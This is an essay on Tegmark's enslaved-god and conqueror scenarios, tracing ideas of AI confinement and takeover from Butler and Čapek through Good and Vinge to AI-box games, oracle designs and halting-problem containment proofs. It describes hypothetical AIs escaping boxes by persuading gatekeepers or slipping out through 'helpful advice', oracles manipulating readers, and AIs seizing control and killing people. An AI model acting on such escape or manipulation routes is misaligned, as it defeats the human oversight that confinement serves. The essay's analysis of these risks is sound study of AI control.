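# Enslaved god and conqueror: two scenarios for humans and a superintelligent AI

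## What the two scenarios say

The enslaved god and the conquerors are two of twelve possible futures with very advanced AI that the physicist Max Tegmark described in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the enslaved-god scenario, people keep an AI far smarter than themselves locked up and live off what it invents. In the conqueror scenario, such an AI takes control of the world and kills everyone. Tegmark works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that tries to prevent powerful new technologies from causing large-scale disasters. The book's title refers to life that can redesign its own body as well as its behaviour. People are Life 2.0 because they can change what they know but little about their bodies.

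The twelve scenarios fill a chapter about the next 10,000 years. Tegmark gives no probabilities for them there, says the list is incomplete and admits that many of the entries give little detail. He thinks "what will happen?" is the wrong question to ask about a machine that people are building, and he wrote the scenarios to help readers decide which future they want. So they mostly describe where things might end up. For the enslaved god and conqueror scenarios, much of the account of how the world might get there is elsewhere in the book, in fiction about an AI named Prometheus.

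### The twelve futures

The institute's summary, Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), has a short entry for each scenario. In the enslaved-god entry, humans confine a superintelligent AI and "use it to produce unimaginable technology and wealth", for good or ill depending on who the controllers are. In the conquerors entry, an AI takes control, decides that people are a "threat/nuisance/waste of resources" and gets rid of them "by a method that we don't even understand". The book's longer version of the conquerors scenario allows for one AI or several.

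Two questions sort the twelve reasonably well: do humans survive, and who is in control afterwards? (In the table, cyborgs are human-machine hybrids and uploads are human minds running on computers.)

| Scenario | What happens | Do humans survive? | Who is in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Property rights let humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace | Yes | Mostly the AIs, which own the most |
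| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Yes | The AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and share a guaranteed income | Yes | Humans, cyborgs and uploads |
| Gatekeeper | An AI blocks any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes very little | Yes | People, within that one limit |
| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people while they feel in charge | Yes | The AI |
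| **Enslaved god** | People confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | Yes | The human controllers |
| **Conquerors** | AI takes control and kills everyone | No | The AI |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | No | The AIs |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Some | The AI |
| 1984 | A surveillance state bans the research that leads to superintelligence | Yes | A human-led state |
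| Reversion | Humanity goes back to pre-modern technology | Some | People |
| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself by other means before superintelligence arrives | No | Nobody |

A few of these cells are judgement calls. Nobody in the libertarian utopia can challenge the AIs' power, and Tegmark doubts that machines that don't need people would keep respecting human property for thousands of years. The gatekeeper could presumably do far more than it does.

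Tegmark himself groups the futures a little differently: those in which superintelligence coexists with people, those in which somebody or something prevents it, and those in which humanity dies out. In four of the five coexistence scenarios (libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, protector god and zookeeper), the AI leaves people alive because it wants to. In the fifth, the enslaved god, it does so because people force it to. This is the only one of the twelve futures in which people command a superintelligence, so everything good about it depends on the restraints holding.

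The conquest scenario also closely resembles another, the descendants scenario. Tegmark points out that, over the billions of years to come, the two differ only in how the last humans feel about their lives and about what will follow them. In the descendants scenario, the charming robot heirs might even be keeping up a pretence until the humans have died happy.

### Goals, boxes and takeovers

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and *superintelligence* as general intelligence far beyond the human level. A superintelligent AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including persuasion and invention. The definition requires neither consciousness nor a robot body. Tegmark argues that an internet connection would be enough for such an AI to cause trouble, because a rich and clever AI could pay or manipulate people to do physical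 tasks for it.

His definition of a goal is just as minimal. A thing has a goal if its behaviour is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. A heat-seeking missile has a goal by this definition, and it endangers its target whether or not machines can really want anything.

A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it wants only because it helps with something else. Tegmark, who calls these ultimate goals and subgoals, never reveals the final goal of Prometheus, the AI in his story. It hardly matters early in the plot, because whatever the goal was, it led to the instrumental goals of acquiring resources and breaking out. For the same reason, the conqueror need not hate anyone. "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence", Tegmark writes, and he compares humanity to ants whose anthill lies in a valley that an engineer is about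 to flood for green electricity.

The two broad ways to keep such a system from doing harm are *alignment* and *confinement*. Alignment means making an AI's goals agree with what its makers, or people generally, want. These can differ, since an AI could be aligned only with a small group of tyrants and serve them faithfully. Confinement, or boxing, means restricting what an AI can access and send out, and the enslaved-god scenario relies on it.

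*Life 3.0* opens with a story in which a secret group inside a company, the Omega Team, runs an AI called Prometheus in a room with no internet connection. Prometheus can send messages and documents only to one computer that the team controls. The team also wants to sell software that Prometheus writes, which is riskier because nobody on the team can fully understand what that software will do. So they run it inside a virtual machine, a program that simulates a stripped-down computer. For a job transcribing speech, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. After each file, the team wipes the simulated computer's memory and reinstalls the program so that it can't learn anything from one job to the next. These precautions keep the team out of computer games and most other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because it can't confine such products on customers'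 machines.

The people who decide how to use a confined AI are its *controllers*, and a *breakout* is the AI's escape from their restrictions.

An *AI takeover* is an event or process after which AI systems, not people, decide what happens to the world. Humans can survive a takeover, as three scenarios in the table show. The zookeeper keeps some humans alive, the benevolent dictator rules people who mostly like the arrangement, and the protector god rules people who may not know it exists. People in these worlds have suffered *disempowerment*, the permanent loss of human control over the future, but not extinction. In the self-destruction scenario, humans go extinct without an AI takeover.

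The conqueror scenario requires an AI to take control and then kill people, so it is a stronger claim than a takeover alone. Someone who argues that AI will end up in charge still has to explain why it would kill people instead of ignoring them or keeping a few. A person could consistently think the takeover is likely but doubt that the killing would follow.

### How one scenario can turn into the other

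The obvious link between the two scenarios is failed confinement. Tegmark tells several versions of a Prometheus breakout, and in each the AI takes control of humanity. But he leaves its final goal open, so a free Prometheus might become a dictator, a hidden protector or a zookeeper as easily as a conqueror. For the enslaved god to become a conqueror, the AI has to escape, gain enough power to overcome everyone who objects, and have goals that give it a reason to remove people.

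The power part assumes that AI improves quickly. In Tegmark's takeover stories, AI goes from below human level to vastly above it within days, and a single entity ends up controlling the Earth. Nobody else has time to copy the technology, which gives that entity a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough to dominate the world. If the same progress took decades, rival companies could catch up, prices for the AI's work would fall, and the easy profits that paid for the takeover would disappear. Tegmark reports that serious researchers disagree about whether progress will be fast or slow, and says that nobody knows yet. His general definition of the conqueror scenario doesn't require fast progress, though, and several AIs that developed slowly could in principle also take over.

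Conquest can also happen without a breakout. In one variant, the Omegas release Prometheus on purpose, confident that its goals match theirs and will still match as it improves itself. If they were wrong, they would have released a conqueror.

Tegmark adapts the other example from *Mind Children*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Astronomers pick up a radio message from an alien civilisation that contains a computer program. When people run the program, it turns out to be an AI that keeps improving itself and takes over the world. It covers the rocky planets with factories and power plants, then surrounds the Sun with structures that capture all its energy and feed it to antennas the size of the solar system. Humanity dies out in the process, with the last survivors convinced that the AI must at least be doing something magnificent. The antennas exist only to send the same message on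 to the next civilisation. Rebroadcasting the message was the AI's final goal, and everything else it did was instrumental to that goal.

Nobody in that story confined the AI or thought to. The example is deliberately far-fetched, but the same problem arises in more ordinary cases. A perfect box protects people only from the AI inside it, not from one that somebody else built and left unboxed.

### When people are the ones attacking

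In the conqueror scenario, the AI acts on its own goals. People can also do terrible things with an AI that does exactly what they tell it to, and Tegmark treats those cases separately.

Tegmark's most extreme example uses "relatively dumb" machines. A superpower builds billions of bumblebee-sized attack drones and programs them to kill anyone who isn't wearing its radio identity tag. A rival superpower builds a similar swarm keyed to a different tag. When war breaks out by accident, everyone on Earth dies, including remote tribes, because nobody wears both tags. Humanity goes extinct, as it does in the conquest scenario, but Tegmark classifies this as self-destruction because no AI has taken over or pursued goals beyond its instructions. Better alignment would not have helped, since the drones had no goals of their own to correct.

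A confined superintelligence raises the same problem at a higher level of ability, so the enslaved-god scenario can go badly wrong even if the AI never escapes. In the opening story, the Omegas use a securely boxed Prometheus to take over the world. Tegmark thinks a group in control of an *intelligence explosion* (an AI improving itself over and over until it reaches superintelligence) might do this within years, and that an uncontrolled AI might do it faster. A takeover by such a group would not be an AI takeover in the sense above, because people would still decide what happens, but everyone outside the group might find it hard to notice the difference.

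### Which future people prefer

Tegmark found no consensus when he tried the scenarios on friends and colleagues, and people who liked one usually disliked something about it too. He also polled the public through his *Superintelligence survey* (2017), which went up on the institute's website on 15 August 2017, about a week before the book came out. The questions cover whether people want superintelligence at all, who should be in control if it arrives, whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of the twelve futures they prefer. The results on the site cover the first 14,866 respondents and may be updated regularly.

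The sample is large but self-selected. Anyone who came across the survey could take it, and its page also advertises the book, so it presumably drew readers who were already interested in AI. More answers from the same sort of reader would not make the sample more representative. We therefore can't tell from the survey what share of the public would choose an enslaved god over, for example, a benevolent dictator.

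Better evidence on opinion in the United States, though on a different question, comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports a national survey of 2,000 adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, more like government oversight of medicines than industry self-regulation. A majority did not support developing even human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the report's title is consistent with that. The enslaved-god scenario assumes that people can control such a system, which is what those respondents wanted proved in advance.

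## 1863 to 1993: machine servants that turn on their makers

Nearly every part of Tegmark's two scenarios existed long before 2017, spread across plays, lectures and letters to newspapers. Stories about artificial beings that harm their makers go back further. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein*, about one such creature, in 1818. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, asked what machines in general might do to humanity.

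### Butler's domesticated humans and Čapek's robots

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory to machines. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so machines evolve through their usefulness to people, as animals do through natural selection. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. If this continues, Butler argued, people are building their own successors and will become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

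Butler expected the machines to be kind owners because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them. They would no more wipe out humanity than a farmer would wipe out his cattle. This is closer to Tegmark's zookeeper than to his conquerors. But the protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and Butler noted that people were keen to bring that about. He imagined their joy at "a fertile union between two steam engines", so it's hard to know how much of the letter he meant. He finished by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that anyone who thought this impossible was admitting that the enslavement had already begun. Osborne's note on the letter records that Butler later reworked it into part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

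The Czech writer Karel Čapek added human extermination to the theme in his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920. The play gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. An island factory makes Čapek's robots from an artificial living substance, not metal, and they look like people. The company sells them around the world as tireless workers who want nothing. Humans live off their labour and stop having children, while governments buy robots to fight their wars. A visitor named Helena Glory, who pities the robots, persuades the factory's physiologist to give a few hundred of them something closer to human feelings. The robots then organise, denounce people as parasites in a manifesto, and kill everyone except a builder called Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do.

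So one play contains both scenarios, in order, but its slaves aren't gods. The robots win because there are so many of them and people have armed them, and the human characters all understand how they are about to die. The company's business manager blames the market, saying the factory kept making robots because the whole world wanted them.

The robots also make the mistake that Butler's argument says they shouldn't. They wear out and can't reproduce, but after Helena burns the only copy of the formula, they kill the people who know how to make more of them. Čapek saves them with an epilogue in which two robots fall in love. A superintelligence would presumably check whether it still needed humans before killing them, so human usefulness might only delay a conquest.

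*R.U.R.* is not a forecast. When critics in London, including George Bernard Shaw, focused on the robots, Čapek replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted on Seton Hill University's page about the play.

### Turing and Wiener: too clever to obey, too fast to correct

The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science who also designed computers, thought that machines would prevail over people by thinking better. He gave his reasons in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. Turing wanted to build machines that learn from experience. Once the method worked, he expected them to overtake people quickly, since machines don't die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. Citing *Erewhon*, he said without much alarm that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines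 to take control". He didn't say how they would do so or what they would do with people afterwards. In another BBC talk that year, he imagined keeping machines subservient by switching off their power at strategic moments, but thought that people would still feel humbled as a species.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained why the switch might not help. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He cited a program that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it.

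Wiener then made two arguments that are easy to run together, and the second is much stronger than the first.

The first is about slavery, which he called self-contradictory as well as cruel. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to be useful and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", Wiener wrote, and he suggested that many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must have ended up controlling their masters. Wiener stated this basic difficulty of the enslaved-god scenario 57 years before Tegmark's book. His argument rests on one analogy. The Greeks had wishes of their own before they were enslaved, and it isn't obvious that a machine must have any. If somebody could build a very intelligent machine whose only final goal was to obey, Wiener's contradiction would disappear. A weaker version of the argument would survive,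 because an owner who can't follow the slave's reasoning still has to trust the slave's goals.

The second argument is about speed, and it applies even if the machine has no wishes and no great intelligence. People control a machine by watching what it does, working out whether that is what they wanted, and stepping in if it isn't. If the machine finishes before they have worked this out, an off switch doesn't help, because nobody knows when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because they lack information about where their limbs are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

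A military version would be worse. Wiener expected that learning machines might one day decide when to launch missiles. They would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably kill everyone. If the rules for scoring the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. He concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started must be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Wiener introduced the idea that a badly chosen goal could cause disaster without rebellion or malice. However, he wasn't thinking of superintelligence, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time.

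### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, removed that ceiling. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a 1959 lecture at IBM, he said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might bring either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. The version that later writers quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Good drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. It goes like this:

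1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again.
4. The result is an *intelligence explosion*, which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

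Step 4 doesn't quite follow "unquestionably", as Good thought it did. A machine that designs better than any human might still have trouble improving on itself, and each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 50% more capable, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and so on. The machine never gets beyond about 2.4 times its original ability, however many redesigns follow. If every redesign instead adds 50%, ten of them multiply its ability by about 58. Good gave no reason to expect the second pattern rather than the first. He did argue that a machine with ordinary human abilities would need only about double the money to become ultraintelligent, but that argument is about how the explosion starts and doesn't show that it would continue.

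In step 5, Good sets the condition that matters for the enslaved god, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. An article on Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often leave this condition out. It is an odd safeguard, because people could trust the machine's advice about its own restraints only if it were already docile, and in that case most of the problem would be solved. Good said little about where the docility would come from. In 1959 he had called it important to give machines "the aim of serving human beings", and in the later paper he expected people to teach the first one somewhat as they teach a child, by reward and punishment.

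Good was nevertheless an enthusiast. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which someone else had put at £100 billion or more. He admitted that the machine's value might be negative ("the sign is uncertain") because the human race might become redundant. He also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before 2000. That was wrong, but his guess that it would use a very large artificial neural network looks much better.

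### Moravec's message from space

Butler, Čapek, Turing, Wiener and Good all assumed that people would build the machine that replaced them. In the story from *Mind Children* (1988) that Tegmark later adapted, Moravec instead had people run a program that arrives by radio and uses up their civilisation to send itself onward. According to the summary in Alexei Turchin's *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search* (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), the program promises its new owners opportunities and deceives them before it starts to copy itself.

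Before Moravec, the astronomer Fred Hoyle had co-written a story about a dangerous program from space, the 1961 BBC serial *A for Andromeda*. In it, scientists build a computer from instructions in an alien signal. They suspect its motives but want the military technology it offers. The heroes destroy it only after they realise it is hostile, whereas Moravec's recipients don't realise in time.

His version also doesn't require hostility, and nobody needs to have designed the message to do harm. Among messages travelling between stars, those that get their recipients to send more copies will become common, as a virus does, whatever happens to the recipients. A machine could therefore destroy people without hating them and without anyone having misstated its purpose. But this reasoning applies to a program with one particular goal, so it is little help in predicting what a human-built AI would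 do. The bait carries over better, because people start the program expecting to profit from what it knows, which is also why they would build an enslaved god.

### Vinge's prisoner

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, combined the enslaved god and the breakout in one argument. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which people would no longer be able to predict or control events. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

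Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but not its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge argued mainly against the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, who had offered the enslaved-god scenario as a serious plan. Drexler accepted that superhuman machines would be dangerous but thought people could surround them with rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

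Vinge argued against physical barriers with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He thought that, given years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

The arithmetic is simple. One day for the masters is a million days for the prisoner, and 1,000,000 ÷ 365.25 is about 2,740 years.

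| Time that passes for the keepers | Thinking time for a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,740 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,500 years |

The prisoner can plot for five years in less than three minutes of outside time. If the keepers leave for ten hours overnight, the prisoner has more than eleven centuries to think about what they said before they left.

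Wiener's fast machine gets ahead of its operators by accident, whereas Vinge's deliberately uses its extra time to escape through the advice it gives them. Nobody can block that advice without removing the reason for keeping the machine.

It is less clear how much this speed would help. The prisoner gets 2,740 years of thought per day but only one day of news, and it can't observe its keepers' reactions any faster than they react. If its plan depends on a fact it doesn't have, it may have to wait. The keepers also own the computer and could slow it down, though they would then get less out of it. The figure of a million is also only an illustration. Good had guessed that computers would send pulses about a million times faster than the brain does, but he still expected an ultraintelligent machine to need an enormous number of parts working in parallel, so faster pulses don't necessarily make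 thought faster by the same amount. Vinge doubted that speed was the most important thing. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might not arrive at a single human insight, and he expected real superhuman intelligence to differ from ours in kind. If anything, that makes his thought experiment more worrying, because the prisoner in it is only a human who thinks quickly.

Vinge had a different argument against building rules into the machine's mind, like the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models. Banning the technology, he thought, would only ensure that somebody else got it first. These arguments depend on how people behave, so they would hold even if somebody invented a perfect way to confine the machine. Vinge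 was still attracted to the dream of "a willing slave" a thousand times as capable as its owner.

### What was still missing in 1993

Vinge gave one paragraph to physical confinement and described no box. Other researchers did not examine confinement in detail until 2002. Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility and thought it might not be the scariest, given how people treat animals. But he gave no reason why a freed machine would want people dead.

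Nobody else had a general reason why machines would turn on their makers either. Čapek's robots resent their masters, Wiener's machines have badly specified goals, and Moravec's program wants to spread, but each motive explains only one story. To be convincing, the conqueror scenario would need an argument that applies to machines with many different goals, including ones that sound harmless.

The writers had also said little about how a superior machine would kill. Čapek's robots kill the way a human army would, and Wiener's war machine would fire missiles that people had built. Moravec made the killing part of a much larger project, and Butler, Turing, Good and Vinge described no method. Vinge wrote that science fiction authors felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what came after superhuman intelligence. A weapon that its victims could not understand would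 have been a natural extension of that idea, but Vinge didn't suggest one.

The people who control the machines hardly appear in these accounts. Vinge's prisoner has "masters", but Vinge doesn't say who they are or what they want its advice for. The closest thing to an exception is Drexler's joke about nanotechnology, repeated by Vinge, that with such capable machines, governments might decide they no longer need citizens.

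## 2002 to 2025: whether a superintelligence can be kept confined

Since Vinge imagined a fast-thinking prisoner, people have studied confinement by playing the prisoner in chat rooms, proving theorems and using AI models to guard stronger ones. Nobody had a superintelligence to test, so applying any of this evidence to one requires some extrapolation.

### Talking to the gatekeeper

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, described an argument between two people about boxing, or confining, an AI. One suggests keeping the AI on sealed hardware, with a text link to its programmers as its only contact with the world. The other replies that a mind much better than a human one would persuade its programmers to release it. The first person can't imagine anything the AI could say that would make them let it out.

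Yudkowsky offered to settle the question with a game. He would play the AI over a private chat channel, and the sceptic would play the gatekeeper, who could release it. If the gatekeeper kept the AI confined, Yudkowsky would pay. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let the AI out.

Those two games had only two agreed rules: they would last at least two hours, and everything except the result would stay secret. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set, and said he had already kept to the AI player's part of it:

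- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may resist in any way, including by ignoring logic or dropping out of character.
- The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story, but nothing in the real world.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count.
- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out, so a cancer cure works if the AI player says it works.
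- Neither player reveals what happened in the conversation unless both agree.

People then began offering him thousands of dollars to play. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped, for a total of three releases in five games. Other people's results are also mixed. Tuxedage, who chose opponents by how much they would pay, reported losing two games as the AI. One lasted two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, with stakes of $300 to play and $750 if the AI won. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a game in which the Gatekeeper let the AI out.

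If the reported releases are genuine, a conversation can persuade even a person determined to keep the box closed to open it. A human played the AI, and a superintelligence should be at least as persuasive.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who knew the winning argument would say that it wouldn't have worked on them. He is probably right, but secrecy also stops anyone from checking whether the gatekeeper gave in to something a real AI could say. A gatekeeper might release the AI out of curiosity, or to make other people take the danger seriously, and the public report would look the same. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later said that interest in the methods had mattered more than the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anybody with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky lost the next two games, which fits that suspicion, though two games can't confirm it. He called the results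 "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Researchers have since run proper experiments on whether AI can persuade people through text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants chatted with a randomly assigned partner, which was a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that discussed something neutral. Three of the studies were about British policy questions and a fourth was about giving real money to Save the Children. The AI was more persuasive than the humans, who included elite debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI models were more persuasive than paid persuaders and political consultants, and in which rich factual content increased persuasion more than tailoring the message to the person.

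So an AI no longer needs to be superintelligent to out-argue skilled humans by text. But the conversations typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and the participants weren't guarding anything. Changing someone's view of a policy should be far easier than getting a trained guard to break the one rule they are there to enforce.

### Useful answers leak

If conversation is the weak point, the controllers could cut it off. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered doing this by putting AIs in a simulated world with no way to act on ours, while people watched from outside to see whether the AIs behaved well.

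Chalmers concluded that perfect confinement of this kind would be impossible, or at least pointless. People must at least observe the AIs to get any use out of them, and whatever people observe is information that has left the box and can change what they do next. The designers would also have to keep information about humanity from getting in, because the more an AI knows about people, the better it can predict what would influence them. Even the design of the simulated world might contain clues about who built it.

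Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape confinement would almost certainly succeed. He still recommended keeping earlier, weaker AIs in simulated worlds, because people could at least study them there for a while and it would be safer than giving them bodies.

A useful box leaks almost by definition, since the AI inside is useful only if information gets out. But a leak may be too small for the AI to escape through. A single yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, while a blueprint for a new machine might carry billions, and controllers can choose how much to let out. Even short answers add up, since twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one message from 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. The enslaved god is a more dangerous case because its controllers want inventions from it, and an invention is a large, complicated message that they can't fully understand.

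A middle option is an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control one. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, and that even this narrow approach was hard to get right. An oracle cannot act directly, but people act on its answers, so an oracle with its own goals could choose answers for their effect on readers.

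One later design tries to remove an oracle's reason to manipulate the people who read its answers. Suppose the controllers ask an oracle to predict next month's rainfall. A random device erases one answer in 20 before anyone sees it. The controllers later compare the erased predictions with the actual rainfall and score the oracle on those alone. People read and use the other 19, but these don't affect the score. An oracle that aims only to maximize its score then has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers, because only the answers they never saw are scored.

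This design shows that a leak needn't be fatal if the AI has no motive to exploit it. But it works only for questions whose answers people will eventually learn without the oracle's help, such as how much it will rain. That mostly excludes questions like how to build a fusion reactor. The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about its score, so confining it still partly depends on solving the alignment problem.

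### A proof about all programs

Controllers might instead try to check whether an AI is safe before running it. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (preprint 2016, journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued from Turing's halting problem that this is impossible in general.

Turing's result concerns the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program isn't enough to find out, because one that hasn't stopped after a year might stop tomorrow. Turing showed that no procedure can answer correctly for every program and input. Suppose one could. Then somebody could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the procedure to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When the contrary program is given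 its own text, it runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts that it will run forever, so the procedure is wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. Their argument uses a short program, which takes another program T and an input I:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    HarmHumans()
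```

HarmHumans() stands for any action that hurts people and takes a finite time. The proof goes as follows:

1. Assume that a checker called Harm(R, D) exists. For every program R and input D, it finishes in a finite time and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE if it wouldn't.
2. Pick any program T and input I. We want to know whether T stops on I.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because T is a pure calculation with no contact with the outside world.
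4. HaltHarm reaches its second line only if its first line finishes. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Without running HaltHarm, ask the checker about it by computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)). The answer is TRUE if T stops on I, and FALSE if it doesn't.
6. We picked T and I freely, so this method solves the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that nothing can do that.
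7. So the checker in step 1 can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy has to solve the same problem as the checker, which is to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

The proof is correct. The title, however, claims a good deal more than the theorem does.

### What the proof leaves open

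The argument applies to more than harm. By Rice's theorem, a more general result, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavior, unless all programs have that behavior or none do. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print the word "hello". Yet a programmer can prove that a particular ten-line program won't. The theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, but it still allows a proof about one program, especially a program designed to make the proof easy.

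Alfonseca and colleagues unintentionally gave a good example of how a problem with no general solution can still be solved in a particular case. To show how quickly this sort of question gets hard, they used the *busy beaver* problem, which asks for the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. For a certain type of very simple machine with five internal states, about 40 candidates had unknown behaviour when they wrote. No general method can solve the problem for every size, but this did not prevent an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge from settling the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The proof used arguments that fitted particular machines and groups of machines.

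The definition of containment is also very strict, since the control strategy must both block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A cautious checker could approve only programs it has proved safe and block everything else. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would sometimes block a safe one. Such a checker is compatible with Turing's result, and controllers who fear extinction would presumably accept a few false alarms.

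As for step 3, the proof assumes that T can compute anything without affecting the outside world, so T starts in a perfect box. The danger comes only from the second line, where HaltHarm has direct access to a harmful action. A designer who could remove every such action wouldn't need to predict what the program will calculate. Chalmers's leak is a better objection to that plan than the halting problem, because a useful AI must show its results to somebody, and nobody knows how to specify in code which results would lead people to do harm.

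Alfonseca and colleagues argued that formal verification, the practice of proving that a program meets a specification, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't be so restricted. That may be true, but it is a judgement about engineering and usefulness that no theorem supports. They also admitted that people run billions of unverified programs every day without disaster, but doubted that the same would hold for a superintelligence.

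Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accepted the impossibility result but argued that, since no test works for every possible AI, people should build AIs from parts and operations already proved safe. They also wanted every system to stop within a fixed number of steps. An ordinary neural network does this each time it produces an output, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic.

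A program that always stops can be checked in principle, though often not in practice. If the input is L bits long, a checker can try all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, but for a message of 100 characters at 8 bits each, that is 2<sup>800</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>240</sup>. Melo and colleagues therefore suggested a filter that inspects each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The filter is only as good as its rule for judging outputs, and they assumed that somebody could write that rule. The guarantee that the program stops can also fail if someone puts the network in a loop, as in an AI agent, where it acts, sees the result and acts again, because the loop might never end.

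Self-improvement makes the problem harder. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied to Melo and colleagues that a safety certificate covers only the system that somebody checked, and a system that rewrites itself becomes a different one. No general procedure can decide whether a system will still be safe after its next rewrite. Having a second AI check the first doesn't solve this, because somebody then has to check the second, and an AI able to audit a general intelligence would itself be one. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no chain of supervisors, however long, gives an unconditional guarantee.

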